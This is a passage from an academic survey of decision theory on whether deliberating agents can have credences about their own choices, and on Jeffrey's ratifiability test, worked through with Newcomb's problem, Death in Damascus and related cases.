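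Ties are another difficulty. If the party and the evening at home were equally good, Levi's reasoning would seem to give each a betting rate of 1. Rabinowicz points out that these can't both be probabilities, since they add up to 2. Levi answers that she should pay the full stake only for a bet that she will take *one* of her best options. Her preferences don't determine what she should pay for a bet on the party alone.

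Hájek has a related case in which he finds red and white wine equally appealing and tosses a fair coin to choose. He should surely have a credence of one half that he will drink the red. Levi could reply that Hájek has chosen to toss the coin, and that the wine he drinks is now an outcome of that option. But then deliberation has ended, at least for someone who is sure to follow the result of the toss.

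### Useless or impossible?

In his 2007 paper, Levi also accepts that an agent can have act credences while deliberating and still be coherent. But the agent can't use them to calculate expected utilities, at least if the principles of choice are to have anything to rule out. Levi therefore calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He also says that the price a deliberating agent would pay for a bet on its own option doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

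Levi and Rabinowicz agree that bets can't measure act credences in the ordinary way. Levi concludes that these credences serve no purpose, while Rabinowicz concludes that philosophers have relied too heavily on bets. Joyce sides with Rabinowicz, and says in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi's arguments rest on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

Spohn has a simpler argument that act credences are useless, which doesn't mention bets. An agent takes the option it likes best, however probable that option may be. Nobody could discover an act credence from such choices, so there is no point in attributing one to the agent. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out some ordinary desires. A farmer, for example, wants rain even though he can't affect the weather. But in the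 standard theory, due to Leonard Savage, how much an agent wants the states of the world that it can't affect makes no difference to its choices.

Rabinowicz asks why an agent should give up a harmless credence when starting to deliberate gives it no evidence against what it believed before. He also thinks act credences can be useful because they help explain why an agent keeps changing its mind in cases like Death in Damascus. Spohn told him that this confuses decision theory with a theory of how people deliberate, which Spohn thinks nobody has. Limiting the subject this way is defensible, but it makes the strong thesis much less exciting, because the thesis then covers only what to leave out of a certain kind of model, not what people believe while they deliberate.

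### Conditional credences without act credences

EDT relies on the conditional credences P(K | A), and the usual formula for them divides by P(A). If the agent has no credence P(A), the formula is undefined. Richard Jeffrey's version has a particular problem because it assigns probabilities to propositions of every kind, including those about what the agent will do. Spohn rejects it for this reason.

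A fairly simple repair is to take the probabilities of outcomes given each act as basic, without deriving them from a ratio, as in the model by Peter Fishburn that Spohn favours. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who believes that the predictor is 90% accurate for either option can then value taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000, without any credence about which she will do. Jeffrey himself later allowed gaps in an agent's probabilities.

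Rabinowicz warns that act credences can return by the back door. Suppose the agent also believes that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, and that 10% of those whom it expects to take both end up taking one. Let a be the agent's credence that it will take one box, and m its credence that the million is there. Then:

- m = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a
- a = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m

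The only solution is a = m = 0.5. An agent with conditional credences in both directions therefore has an act credence, so a defender of the strong thesis has to say that the agent lacks some of those conditional credences. Levi thinks descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually specify how likely the agent is to do what the predictor expects. The agent can get the conditional credences that EDT needs from this only by using a credence about the prediction, which then fixes an act credence. He concludes that these cases aren't proper decision problems and so can't show that EDT and CDT conflict.

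The strong thesis also excludes credences about any event that the agent's choice is evidence for. In Death in Damascus, the man's credence d that Death goes to Damascus was 0.9 − 0.8q, where q is his credence that he will flee. If d is 0.5, then q must be 0.5 too, so if he can't have a value for q he can't have one for d. CDT then has nothing to say about what staying is worth, since that was 10 − 10d. EDT still gives staying a value of 1 and fleeing a value of 0. Hájek, too, argues that CDT seems to need act credences in cases like this. So a thesis that looks like a threat to EDT may be more damaging to its rival. (Newcomb's problem is easier for causal decision theorists, because taking both boxes is better by 1,000 at every value of p.)

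### What game theorists would lose

Game theorists often assume that players begin with common priors, meaning they all assign the same probabilities to every combination of acts. Suppose Ann and Bob approach a crossroads with a traffic light. Half the time Ann has green and drives on while Bob waits, and half the time it is the other way round. Neither could do better by ignoring the light if the other obeys it. This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which each player does best by following a signal as long as the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players with common priors will be in such an equilibrium.

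Ann's probability of driving on is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which she drives on, here 0.5. The common prior thus includes a credence about her own act. This might be less of a problem if she held that credence before she began deliberating, because Levi allows credences about later choices. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether Aumann's result would hold without the assumption, and concedes that the strong thesis may have serious consequences here. Levi agrees and treats this as a reason to be wary of correlated equilibrium.

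Another common assumption is that the players have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player then knows that he is rational. If he can also work out which of his options are rational, he knows that he won't take any of the others, so even the weak thesis conflicts with this assumption.

Frederic Schick proposed a replacement in which each player believes that everyone *else* is rational, that everyone else believes the same about the other players, and so on. I can then believe that you think I am rational without having to agree with you. Rabinowicz thinks this is enough for games in which everyone moves once, because a player needs to predict the others' choices but not his own. In games with several moves, players may also have to predict their own later choices, but most defenders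 of the thesis allow such predictions.

Levi also concludes that making a series of choices one at a time is not equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start, though theorists often assume it is. His reason is that someone who chooses a plan treats next week's act as an option today, while someone who chooses step by step can only predict it.

This distinction between present and later choices is less clear for forgetful agents. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he is at the first exit and has credence p that he would drive on at the second, driving on now has an expected value of 4(1 − p) + p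 = 4 − 3p.

The driver therefore needs an estimate of what he would do at the other exit. But as Rabinowicz points out, he will have the same beliefs and preferences there and will choose the same way, so the estimate also applies to the choice he is making now. If he can't have a credence about his present choice, he can't calculate what driving on is worth. Before leaving, he could have worked out that the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3 on average. But if Levi is right, choosing that plan isn't the same as making the choices in it, and the driver still has to decide what to do when he reaches an exit.

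## What are probabilities about your own options, and what are they for?

The absent-minded driver can't calculate the value of driving on without a credence about his own choice. Hájek thinks the rest of us need such credences too, and that forbidding them would undermine much of the accepted theory of rational credence. His standard example is a diner who can order red or white wine this evening.

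### Credences that vanish and come back

This morning the diner has a credence of one half that he will order the red. Levi allows this, because the diner isn't choosing yet. At 7 p.m. the diner opens the wine list and starts to deliberate. The strong thesis implies that he now has no credence at all that he will order the red. A minute later he settles on it and is almost certain that he will drink it. Hájek objects that no evidence explains either change. When the diner opens the wine list, he learns nothing that should make him give up an opinion he held all day.

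The usual rule for revising credences is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, its new credence in any claim X should equal its old conditional credence P(X | E). For example, someone with credence 1/4 that the top card of a pack is a heart should raise it to 1/2 on learning that the card is red. No step of this kind turns one half into no credence. The return is awkward too, because the usual formula for P(X | E) needs a credence in E, and at 7 p.m. the diner has none that he will order the red. (Taking conditional credences as basic would solve this second problem but not the first.)

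The strong thesis also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which requires a person's credence now to equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If you think tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave you 80% or 20% confident of rain, you should be 50% confident today. The diner expects that at 7 p.m. he will have no credence about the red wine, so he has nothing to average.

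Gaps in credences about one's own options also create gaps in other credences, as they did in the Damascus man's credence about Death. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. A credence of 0.3 that she will worry would give him a credence of 0.3 that he will go there, so he can't have a credence about her worrying without having one about his choice. The same is true if he thinks she will worry with probability 0.9 if he chooses Iraq and 0.2 if he chooses Italy, since a credence of 0.55 that she will worry then fixes his credence in Iraq at 0.5. If he has a twin who he is sure will choose as he does, he can't have a credence about the twin's holiday either.

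In another of Hájek's cases, you use a lot of evidence to form a credence about what someone will decide, then discover that she is you. It would be odd if your credence vanished at that moment. Or you may know about two people's decisions without knowing which of the two you are. To be sure of obeying the strong thesis, you would have to give up your credences about both, even if you were 99.9% sure which one was you.

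Hájek's most natural example is a choice between jobs at two universities. While the candidate is still deliberating, one dean raises the salary by $10,000. The candidate will surely now think she is more likely to take that job.

### Miss Marple in the garden

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that gaps like these are everywhere. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. A constable who reported that she was still 75% confident would mislead his inspector, but he has no better number to give, because she has left her old credence and not yet settled on a new one. If she thinks a guilty butler would kill again, she is also between credences about a second murder. Taken literally, Conditionalization and Reflection therefore fail for anyone who needs time to think.

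This is a good reason not to take the two rules literally, but it is less clear that Marple has no credence. If the cook asks whether it is safe to be alone with the butler this afternoon, Marple can't reasonably reply that she will have no opinion until tea. She would probably base her advice on a probability close to 75%. The comparison is also imperfect because Marple is considering evidence about the butler, whereas the diner is thinking about wine and not gathering evidence about himself. Liu and Price recognise this difference and give a separate explanation for it, based on how people answer questions about their own minds.

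### Planning around an unfinished choice

People often have to plan around a decision of their own that they haven't made yet, just as the cook needs an answer before Marple has finished thinking. Fernandes points out that predicting what you will decide can help you make these other plans. Suppose the woman with the job offer in another city has a month to answer, but her landlord wants to know by Friday whether she will renew her lease. Renewing and then leaving would cost her $3,000. Giving up the flat and then staying in town would cost her $1,000. If g is her credence that she will take the job, the expected cost is $3,000g if she renews and $1,000(1 − g) if she gives up the flat, so she should renew only if g is below 1/4.

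Levi could say that, since she won't settle the matter this week, she is predicting a later choice, which he allows. But she has been deliberating about the job all along. If this is why her credence is acceptable, the strong thesis covers only the moment when she makes up her mind, not deliberation as a whole.

Hájek thinks the main purpose of any credence is to represent uncertainty, and people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do. He also finds act credences in game theory, for example in "trembling hand" equilibrium, where every player allows for a tiny chance that any player, themselves included, will make a slip. But a defender of the strong thesis can accept a credence about a slip, because a slip isn't something the player chooses. Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation is a better example, because it revises act credences at every step.

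### A thirty per cent record

Hájek's diner is an easy case, because he will drink whatever he decides to drink. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts most of Hájek's criticisms but thinks such cases hide a real puzzle. She takes her main example from Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, and she has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

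The same puzzle arises for people who marry or give up smoking, and for students from groups that are rare in their chosen profession. Vavova cites a 2003 estimate that women held 16.6% of full-time philosophy posts in the United States. A teacher who knows such figures seems forced to choose between discouraging her women students and encouraging them to believe something unlikely.

In Vavova's next version of the example, the woman would certainly do the training, but the race admits runners by lottery and she has a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker would offer the same odds in both cases, but in the first the uncertainty is about whether she will keep training, which she can decide. If she treated her own perseverance as a matter of luck, she would be mistaken about what is up to her, and she might give up because of it. Ignoring her record would also be a mistake. A smoker who forgets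 how hard it is to quit may try to do it without help in the most stressful week of the year. Vavova therefore concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction without excluding it.

She sketches two ways this might work. The runner's credence that she will give up might be lower than the 70% her record suggests, because giving up is under her control. This would violate the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a matching credence. Alternatively, the runner might accept the 70% estimate but be less sure of it than she would be of an estimate about the lottery.

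The second suggestion is more plausible, since a few broken resolutions are weaker evidence than the published odds of a lottery. But they are weaker evidence for the bookmaker too, so this difference isn't due to deliberation. The marathon also depends on months of later choices, and both Levi and the later Spohn allow credences about those. So Vavova has found a serious problem about making resolutions, but it gives little support to a ban on credences about the choice an agent is making now.

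### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce gives act credences a role in producing choices. He agrees with Levi that they can't justify a choice. But explaining why someone acted is different from showing that the act was a good idea, and Joyce thinks the explanation needs beliefs about one's own decisions. Roughly, his argument is this:

1. An agent regards an act as fully under its control only if it believes that deciding on the act would cause it, and that deciding against the act would prevent it.
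2. To reach a deliberate decision, the agent must also form beliefs about which decision it is making.
3. These beliefs together produce an act credence. If the diner is 70% confident that he is deciding on the red, he must be 70% confident that he will order it.

Liu and Price point out that the first step doesn't require any credence about the decision, because someone can know what each decision would cause without having a view on which one they will make. The argument therefore depends on the second step.

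Joyce sees that the second step looks suspicious. A diner who switches from white to red goes from being certain of one decision to being certain of the other, perhaps without learning anything new. Ordinarily, it would be irrational to change one's beliefs like this.

His answer draws on Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman. In 1957 Anscombe described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopping list, because the agent is supposed to make the world match it, whereas most beliefs are like the detective's record. Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs can also guide action as the list does.

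Joyce applies this idea to the decision. On his account, the diner who ends his deliberation by believing that he is deciding on the red decides on it by believing this. Fernandes explains that Joyce and the philosopher Jenann Ismael compare this to promising. Someone who says "I promise" makes the promise by saying so, and doesn't first need evidence that he will make it.

Joyce therefore holds that an agent who is still deliberating can legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. He calls this the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. A diner who has ordered white on 49 of the last 50 evenings needn't be 98% confident that he will order it tonight. The thesis covers only acts that the agent is deliberating about now and believes depend entirely on its decision, so the marathon runner can't use it to dismiss her record.

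### What stops this from being wishful thinking?

A gambler is thinking wishfully if wanting his horse to win makes him confident that it will. The diner's attraction to the red likewise makes him confident that he will order it. Joyce replies that the gambler's confidence has no effect on the horse, while the diner's growing confidence that he is deciding on the red gives him more evidence that he will order it.

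This needs some care when the confidence is partial. Levi notes that a judgement of probability is neither true nor false, so a credence of 0.6 can't literally make itself true. At best it can match the chance that it helps to produce. We can illustrate the difference between the diner and the marathon runner with some invented numbers:

| Credence that one will do it | Resulting chance of ordering the red | Resulting chance of finishing the training |
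|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The diner's credence is accurate whatever its value. The runner's confidence raises her chance of finishing, but only a credence of 0.3 matches the chance it produces. Being certain of success would more than double her chance of finishing, but she would still be overconfident. This gives Joyce a good reason to restrict his thesis to acts that depend only on the present decision.

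Even the diner's case is disputed. Fernandes objects that a guarantee of being right after forming a belief isn't a reason to form it, as with Carlo and his Christmas presents. Her other example, Raamy, is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. But he knows he is too frightened of crocodiles to form that belief. The belief would make itself true, yet Raamy doesn't feel free to swim. Self-fulfilling beliefs can therefore explain the feeling of freedom only if people already seem able to form them at will. Fernandes thinks that this ability, once assumed, would explain the feeling without the self-fulfilling beliefs.

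Hieronymi offers a simpler defence. She would argue that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until something shows that they are unreliable, they can go from having reasons to take a walk to expecting to take one, without first collecting evidence that they do what they decide. The expectation isn't wishful, because the reasons behind it are the ones that will lead them to go. This seems a better answer than Joyce's, and it doesn't require a decision to be a belief. It also fits the case of the marathon runner, whose broken resolutions are the kind of evidence that could undermine the entitlement.

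### Toast, today and tomorrow

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. The philosopher Roy Edgley called this *transparency*, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather. You can't do this with other people's beliefs or with your own from last week, which you have to discover from evidence about the believer.

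Richard Moran extended the idea to action. When you ask yourself what you are going to do now, the question normally becomes what you *should* do, and you answer it by thinking about the options. Knowing what you will do is still knowledge about yourself, but you have it because you have made up your mind.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house. On your first morning, the owner asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. Your first answer is an order, which she can charge you for, and your second is a forecast. You keep forecasting toast and then not ordering it, so after a week she asks sarcastically whether you will have toast today and whether you *expect* to order toast today. The second question now seems to be the same as the first.

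This may have an ordinary explanation. You might be unable to think about both questions at once, your expectations might be changing too fast to report, or a forecast might be pointless once you have ordered. Your phone could avoid the first problem by forecasting your order while you think. But Liu and Price believe the deeper reason is that deliberating means taking responsibility for the answer. The phone doesn't share this responsibility, so it isn't part of the agent who is deciding.

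Liu and Price use transparency to answer another of Hájek's arguments. Hájek finds it strange that onlookers are allowed credences about your choice and you are not, even though you know your own inclinations better than they do. Liu and Price reply that only you can find out what you will do by deciding, and that while you are deciding you put the ordinary evidence aside.

Transparency convincingly explains how people normally answer such questions, but it doesn't show that they can't answer them in any other way. A guest who has had toast on 19 of the last 20 mornings could sensibly tell the owner, "Probably, I usually do, but give me a minute." That reply would help the owner decide whether to start slicing bread.

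### Is the argument only about words?

Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict its choice, and Joyce insists that it can. Liu and Price think the two largely agree without realising it, because Levi means a prediction based on evidence and Joyce means a belief that the agent forms in deciding, whatever the earlier evidence.

| | Levi, as Liu and Price read him | Joyce |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent forms in deciding | An intention, which is not a belief | An intention, which includes a belief that makes itself true |
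| Earlier evidence about the choice | Has no place in deliberation | The agent may ignore it |

On this reading, the Evidential Autonomy Thesis is the same claim as the crowding-out thesis. Liu and Price find Joyce's version slightly too weak because he makes ignoring the evidence optional. They think a deliberating agent has stopped treating its choice as something to find out about, so it can't choose to follow the evidence.

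They are probably right that little depends on whether we call an intention a kind of belief. But Fernandes identifies a difference that better definitions won't remove. Suppose Tamsin is wondering whether to stay up reading, and someone completely reliable tells her that she will go to bed. She fully believes it, and this is an ordinary belief based on ordinary evidence, whether or not we also call intentions beliefs. Joyce thinks she can still sensibly deliberate, while Levi thinks she can't, because staying up is no longer a serious possibility for her.

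A second difference appears in the 2009 talk in which Joyce describes the act credences that people have during deliberation as "just predictions about future behavior". An agent notices that an option looks better than its overall prospects, expects to become more strongly motivated to take it, and so thinks it more likely that it will. That is an inference from evidence about itself. (Joyce gives act credences another meaning once deliberation has run its course. If several options are then equally good, the credences measure how strongly the agent's motives favour each.)

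Liu and Price can reply that they rule out evidence only within each step of deliberation. Between steps, the agent can observe which way it is leaning and predict its choice from that. This is consistent, but it gives up most of the strong thesis. An agent who deliberates for an evening could then have many act credences along the way, whereas in 1977 Spohn thought that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to have probabilities for things under their control.

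These differences can affect what an agent should do. Joyce holds that people shouldn't act on their expected utilities until these reflect all the available evidence about what their acts would cause. For the man in Damascus, this includes evidence about which city he is likely to choose. Levi holds that the man can't use a credence about his own choice to calculate expected utilities. Hájek reports a compromise from Price, who suggested in 2015 that deliberating agents may have act credences that are disconnected from their decisions, as if by a clutch. That wouldn't help the man in Damascus, who needs his act credence to estimate where Death will be.

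## When does a decision still look best once it is final?

The man in Damascus does not need a credence about what he will choose if he supposes that he has already chosen. He can imagine having decided to stay, work out where he would then expect Death to be, and check whether staying would still look better than fleeing. Richard Jeffrey proposed this test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). His slogan for it was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen", and he called a decision that passes the test *ratifiable*.

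### Room for an accident

Jeffrey had come to think that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas EDT recommends taking one. He hoped to correct EDT without bringing in causes, by telling agents to choose ratifiable options. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, states the test precisely. Write A* for the final decision to take option A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

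V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*)

where V(B | A*) is the evidential value of doing B after finally deciding on A. Its weights are the credences P(K | B and A*).

The comparison makes sense only if an agent who has finally decided on A might still do B. In Jeffrey's examples, a prisoner is deciding whether to confess. A stroke might stop him after he has decided to confess, or a truth drug might make him confess after he has decided not to. Changing his mind doesn't count, because then the decision wasn't final. Such accidents can be arbitrarily unlikely, but if the agent is certain that none will happen, B and A* together have probability 0 and the usual formula for the weights divides by zero.

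Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem detects what the agent will decide with 90% accuracy, but cannot foresee accidents in carrying out the decision. Then, given the agent's decision, the act itself provides no further evidence about what is in the boxes.

| Final decision | Credence that the million is there | Value of taking the opaque box only | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
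| Both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

An agent who has decided on one box would do better by accidentally taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on both boxes would do worse by accidentally taking only one. Ordinary EDT compares the 900,000 in the first row with the 101,000 in the second, while Jeffrey's test compares the two values within each row.

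In Death in Damascus, neither option still looks best once the man's decision is final. After a final decision to stay, staying is worth 1 and fleeing 8, and after a final decision to flee, fleeing is worth 0 and staying 9. This is the clearest form of decision instability. It is a feature of the man's credences and utilities and doesn't mean he is indecisive, since he might make up his mind in a second and still face it. Someone with two equally good job offers may dither for weeks without any instability, because leaning towards one job doesn't make the other look better.

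### When a slip is evidence

Jeffrey's own example was the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. EDT favours silence, because a prisoner who stays silent can expect the other to do the same. But if he has finally decided to confess, the other probably has too, and staying silent by accident would mean serving ten years instead of four. If he has finally decided to stay silent, the other probably has too, and confessing by accident would mean going free instead of serving a year. Only confessing is therefore ratifiable, which was the answer Jeffrey wanted.

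Bas van Fraassen showed that this result fails if whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision will probably stop the other too. A prisoner who had decided to confess but then found himself silent could expect the other to be silent as well, so he would serve one year instead of four. Under this assumption, only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought the prisoners should confess, and he conceded in the book that his test fails in some cases.

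Sobel doesn't find this variant very plausible, since two prisoners rarely both have strokes. He gives a more natural case, in which a woman at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences her.

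Suppose getting popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, and staying seated 0 if there is no popcorn and −2 if there is some. If her credence that there is popcorn is 0.01, going has a causal expected utility of −9.8 and staying has one of −0.02, so she should clearly stay. But staying isn't ratifiable. If she finally decided to stay and then found herself walking to the lobby, the advertisement would probably have influenced her, so there would probably be popcorn, and walking would look worth almost 10. Going is ratifiable, because after a final decision to go she would be nearly sure there was popcorn, even if a stroke then kept her in her seat. By Jeffrey's test, she should therefore go, although she is now nearly sure there is no popcorn.

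### A test without accidents

Both failures arise because the test treats a slip between decision and act as evidence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, avoids this with a definition that needs no slips. We suppose that the agent takes A, and then use the resulting credences to evaluate every option:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The weights are the same for all options, so the agent never has to consider doing B after deciding on A. The values for Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus are the same whether we suppose acts or decisions.

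This definition makes confessing the only ratifiable option again, even in van Fraassen's variant. In the popcorn case, it makes both options ratifiable. Going is strong evidence that there is popcorn, and staying is strong evidence that there isn't, so each option looks best if we suppose that the woman chooses it. The definition no longer rules out the sensible option, but it doesn't favor that option over the other.

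A drawback is that the states K must be things the agent's acts don't influence, so someone has to judge what causes what before applying the test. Skyrms points out that an agent who has made this judgement can find the best option more simply, by calculating ordinary causal expected utility. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, likewise argues that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose CDT. The table for Newcomb's problem supports this view. Two-boxing pays 1,000 more in each row because we kept the contents of the boxes fixed while varying the act, which is already the causal decision theorist's reason for taking both boxes.

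Skyrms also proves that, under three conditions, an agent who aims for a ratifiable option ends deliberation with the option that has the highest causal expected utility. The agent must deliberate until it is certain of taking some option A, A must remain ratifiable right up to that moment, and the agent's conditional credences must change without sudden jumps. Once the agent is certain of A, supposing A changes nothing, so U(B | A) is just U(B). If some B were better than A at the end, B would already have been better, supposing A, just before the end. That can't be, because A was still ratifiable then.

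### None, or more than one

In *Back to ratificationism?*, a post on his blog, Schwarz objects that a rule for choosing among ratifiable options gives no guidance when there aren't any. In Death in Damascus, no option is ratifiable, so the rule can't be used to determine what the man should do.

Skyrms shows that instability also limits what agents can know about themselves. Suppose an agent knows how it would break any tie, and knows that it will finish thinking, update on whatever it learns, and then take the best option. Then it must already be certain that it will take a ratifiable option. If A is best given each piece of information that would lead the agent to choose A, then A is also best given only that the agent has learned one of those pieces. For this agent, supposing that it has learned one of them is equivalent to supposing that it takes A.

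In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knows it will take a best option has credence 0 that it will take one box, even before it starts deliberating. In Death in Damascus, no agent can know this about itself, because no option is ratifiable. Skyrms illustrates this with a mean demon who punishes people for being predictable. An agent loses 50 if it chooses the first option and the demon predicted that, 100 if it chooses the second and the demon predicted that, and nothing if the demon predicted wrongly. If we allow ties, an agent can know that it will take a best option, but only if its credence that the demon predicted the first is exactly 2/3. Both options are then worth −33.3, so both are best.

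A nice demon creates the opposite problem. It predicts which of two options someone will choose, then pays 1 for the first and 2 for the second if it was right, and nothing if it was wrong. If it never errs, both options are ratifiable. Someone who has settled on the first expects 1 and thinks the second would have paid nothing. EDT still prefers the second, because choosing it is evidence of a payoff of 2. Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent and gradual way of deliberating brings EDT and CDT into agreement from every starting point.

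### Regret and error

Whichever city the man chooses, he can foresee that he will wish he had chosen the other. Joyce describes a strong principle, which forbids any choice you know you will regret once you have made it, and a weak one, which forbids such a choice only if you have an alternative you wouldn't regret. Both rule out taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the Damascus case, the strong principle rules out both cities, while the weak one allows either.

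This regret doesn't prove that the man made a mistake. A choice is mistaken if the agent had a better one available, given what it knew at the time. The man regrets his choice because making it gives him evidence against it, and choosing the other city would have given him equally good evidence against that choice. He is unlucky to face this situation, but that doesn't show he handled it badly. A causal decision theorist will say that the one-boxer's regret is different, because a better option was available.

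Whether people have reason to regret a choice is also a poor guide to how well they do. One-boxers have reason to regret their choice, but they usually end up much richer than two-boxers, who don't. Someone who takes the nice demon's first option also has no reason for regret, but people who take the second end up with twice as much.

### Jeffrey's second thoughts

Jeffrey later gave up on Newcomb's problem. In his chapter *Decision*, he says that ratifiability failed in certain cases. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of people endlessly climbing a staircase without getting any higher, in which each step makes sense but the whole is impossible.

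Jeffrey argues from a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. In his version, a smoker has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke if she has the bad form of the gene and a 50% chance if she has the good one. If she is 30% confident that she has the bad form, her credence that she will continue is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Thinking may teach her more about her genes, but it can't raise her credence above 0.9 or lower it below 0.5, so quitting for certain isn't an option for her. Jeffrey says she is finding out how her mind is already made up more than she is making it up.

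Joyce replies that when an agent decides, it forms a self-fulfilling belief about its act and so creates evidence that outweighs such correlations. This reply is more convincing for taking two boxes than for quitting smoking. People who resolve to quit often fail, but almost anyone who decides to take two boxes can do so, as Jeffrey admits.

### What an agent learns by acting

Once an agent is certain that it is taking A, the causal and evidential values of A are equal, because P(K) and P(K | A) are then the same. The evidential values of the other options become undefined, since those options have probability 0. Their causal values are still defined, so an agent that has irrevocably taken one box can calculate that taking both would have been worth 901,000. It couldn't calculate this regret from the evidential formula alone.

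If acting will improve an agent's beliefs about what its act causes, perhaps the agent should take a shortcut and use those beliefs before acting. Andy Egan argued for this in 2007 with a case to which Joyce adds numbers. A woman has a gun aimed at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he will have her tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. She has a 30% chance of having a brain lesion that makes people miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

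Shooting initially looks worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But people who shoot have a 75% chance of having the lesion, so on learning that she was shooting, she would value it at 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. Egan concludes that she shouldn't shoot and that CDT is wrong to say she should. (Neither option is ratifiable. If she refrains, her chance of having the lesion falls to 12.5%, and shooting looks worth 7.5.)

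Egan wanted to keep causal notions and didn't dispute that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses a result of Gibbard and Harper to show how hard it is to hold both views. They had formulated CDT with credences in conditionals such as "if I shot, I would hit". Egan's argument requires the credence in that conditional given that the woman does shoot. But if she does shoot, the conditional is true if she hits and false if she misses. So, writing A → K for "if I did A, K would hold",

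P(A → K | A) = P((A → K) and A) / P(A) = P(K and A) / P(A) = P(K | A)

The last term is the weight that EDT uses, so evaluating each act by the causal beliefs one would have after doing it is equivalent to EDT. Under this rule, the woman should not shoot, but one-boxing is also worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. Ratifiability does not reduce to EDT because it evaluates all the options using the credences one would have given a single act.

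Someone might object that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, only a chance of heads. Fusco proves that the collapse still occurs if the conditionals are about chances instead of outcomes. A causal decision theorist could reply that Egan has merely restated EDT. But Fusco thinks Egan's argument still has some force, since we normally expect our later, better-informed beliefs to be more reliable.

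She therefore questions whether an agent who acts should update by conditionalization, since accepting a statement doesn't always work that way. If you accept that it might rain, your credence in rain must be above 0, but conditionalizing can't raise a credence that starts at 0. She suggests that conditionals about chances have their own rule, by which an agent who acts adopts the chances it already believed the act would bring about. Applied strictly, this rule would leave the woman 70% confident of hitting her target even after she knew she was shooting, which seems to ignore evidence about her own brain.

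### Same beliefs, different prizes

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT differently, by accepting that agents learn from what they are about to do. She responds to a dilemma from Adam Elga, in which an agent faces two choices about whether to raise its hand. In the first, raising its hand is a bet on the truth of a set of deterministic laws that the agent strongly believes. In the second, the agent gets a large prize if the distant past and those laws together imply that it raises its hand, and a small extra prize for keeping its hand down. Causal decision theorists want to raise the hand in the first case and keep it down in the second. Elga proves, on plausible assumptions, that no single set of credences allows CDT to recommend both.

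Fusco replies that the agent may have the same credences when it first hears of either choice but different ones when it acts. In her example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, is 75% confident that a very good predictor expects her to stay there tonight rather than take a free bus to Secaucus.

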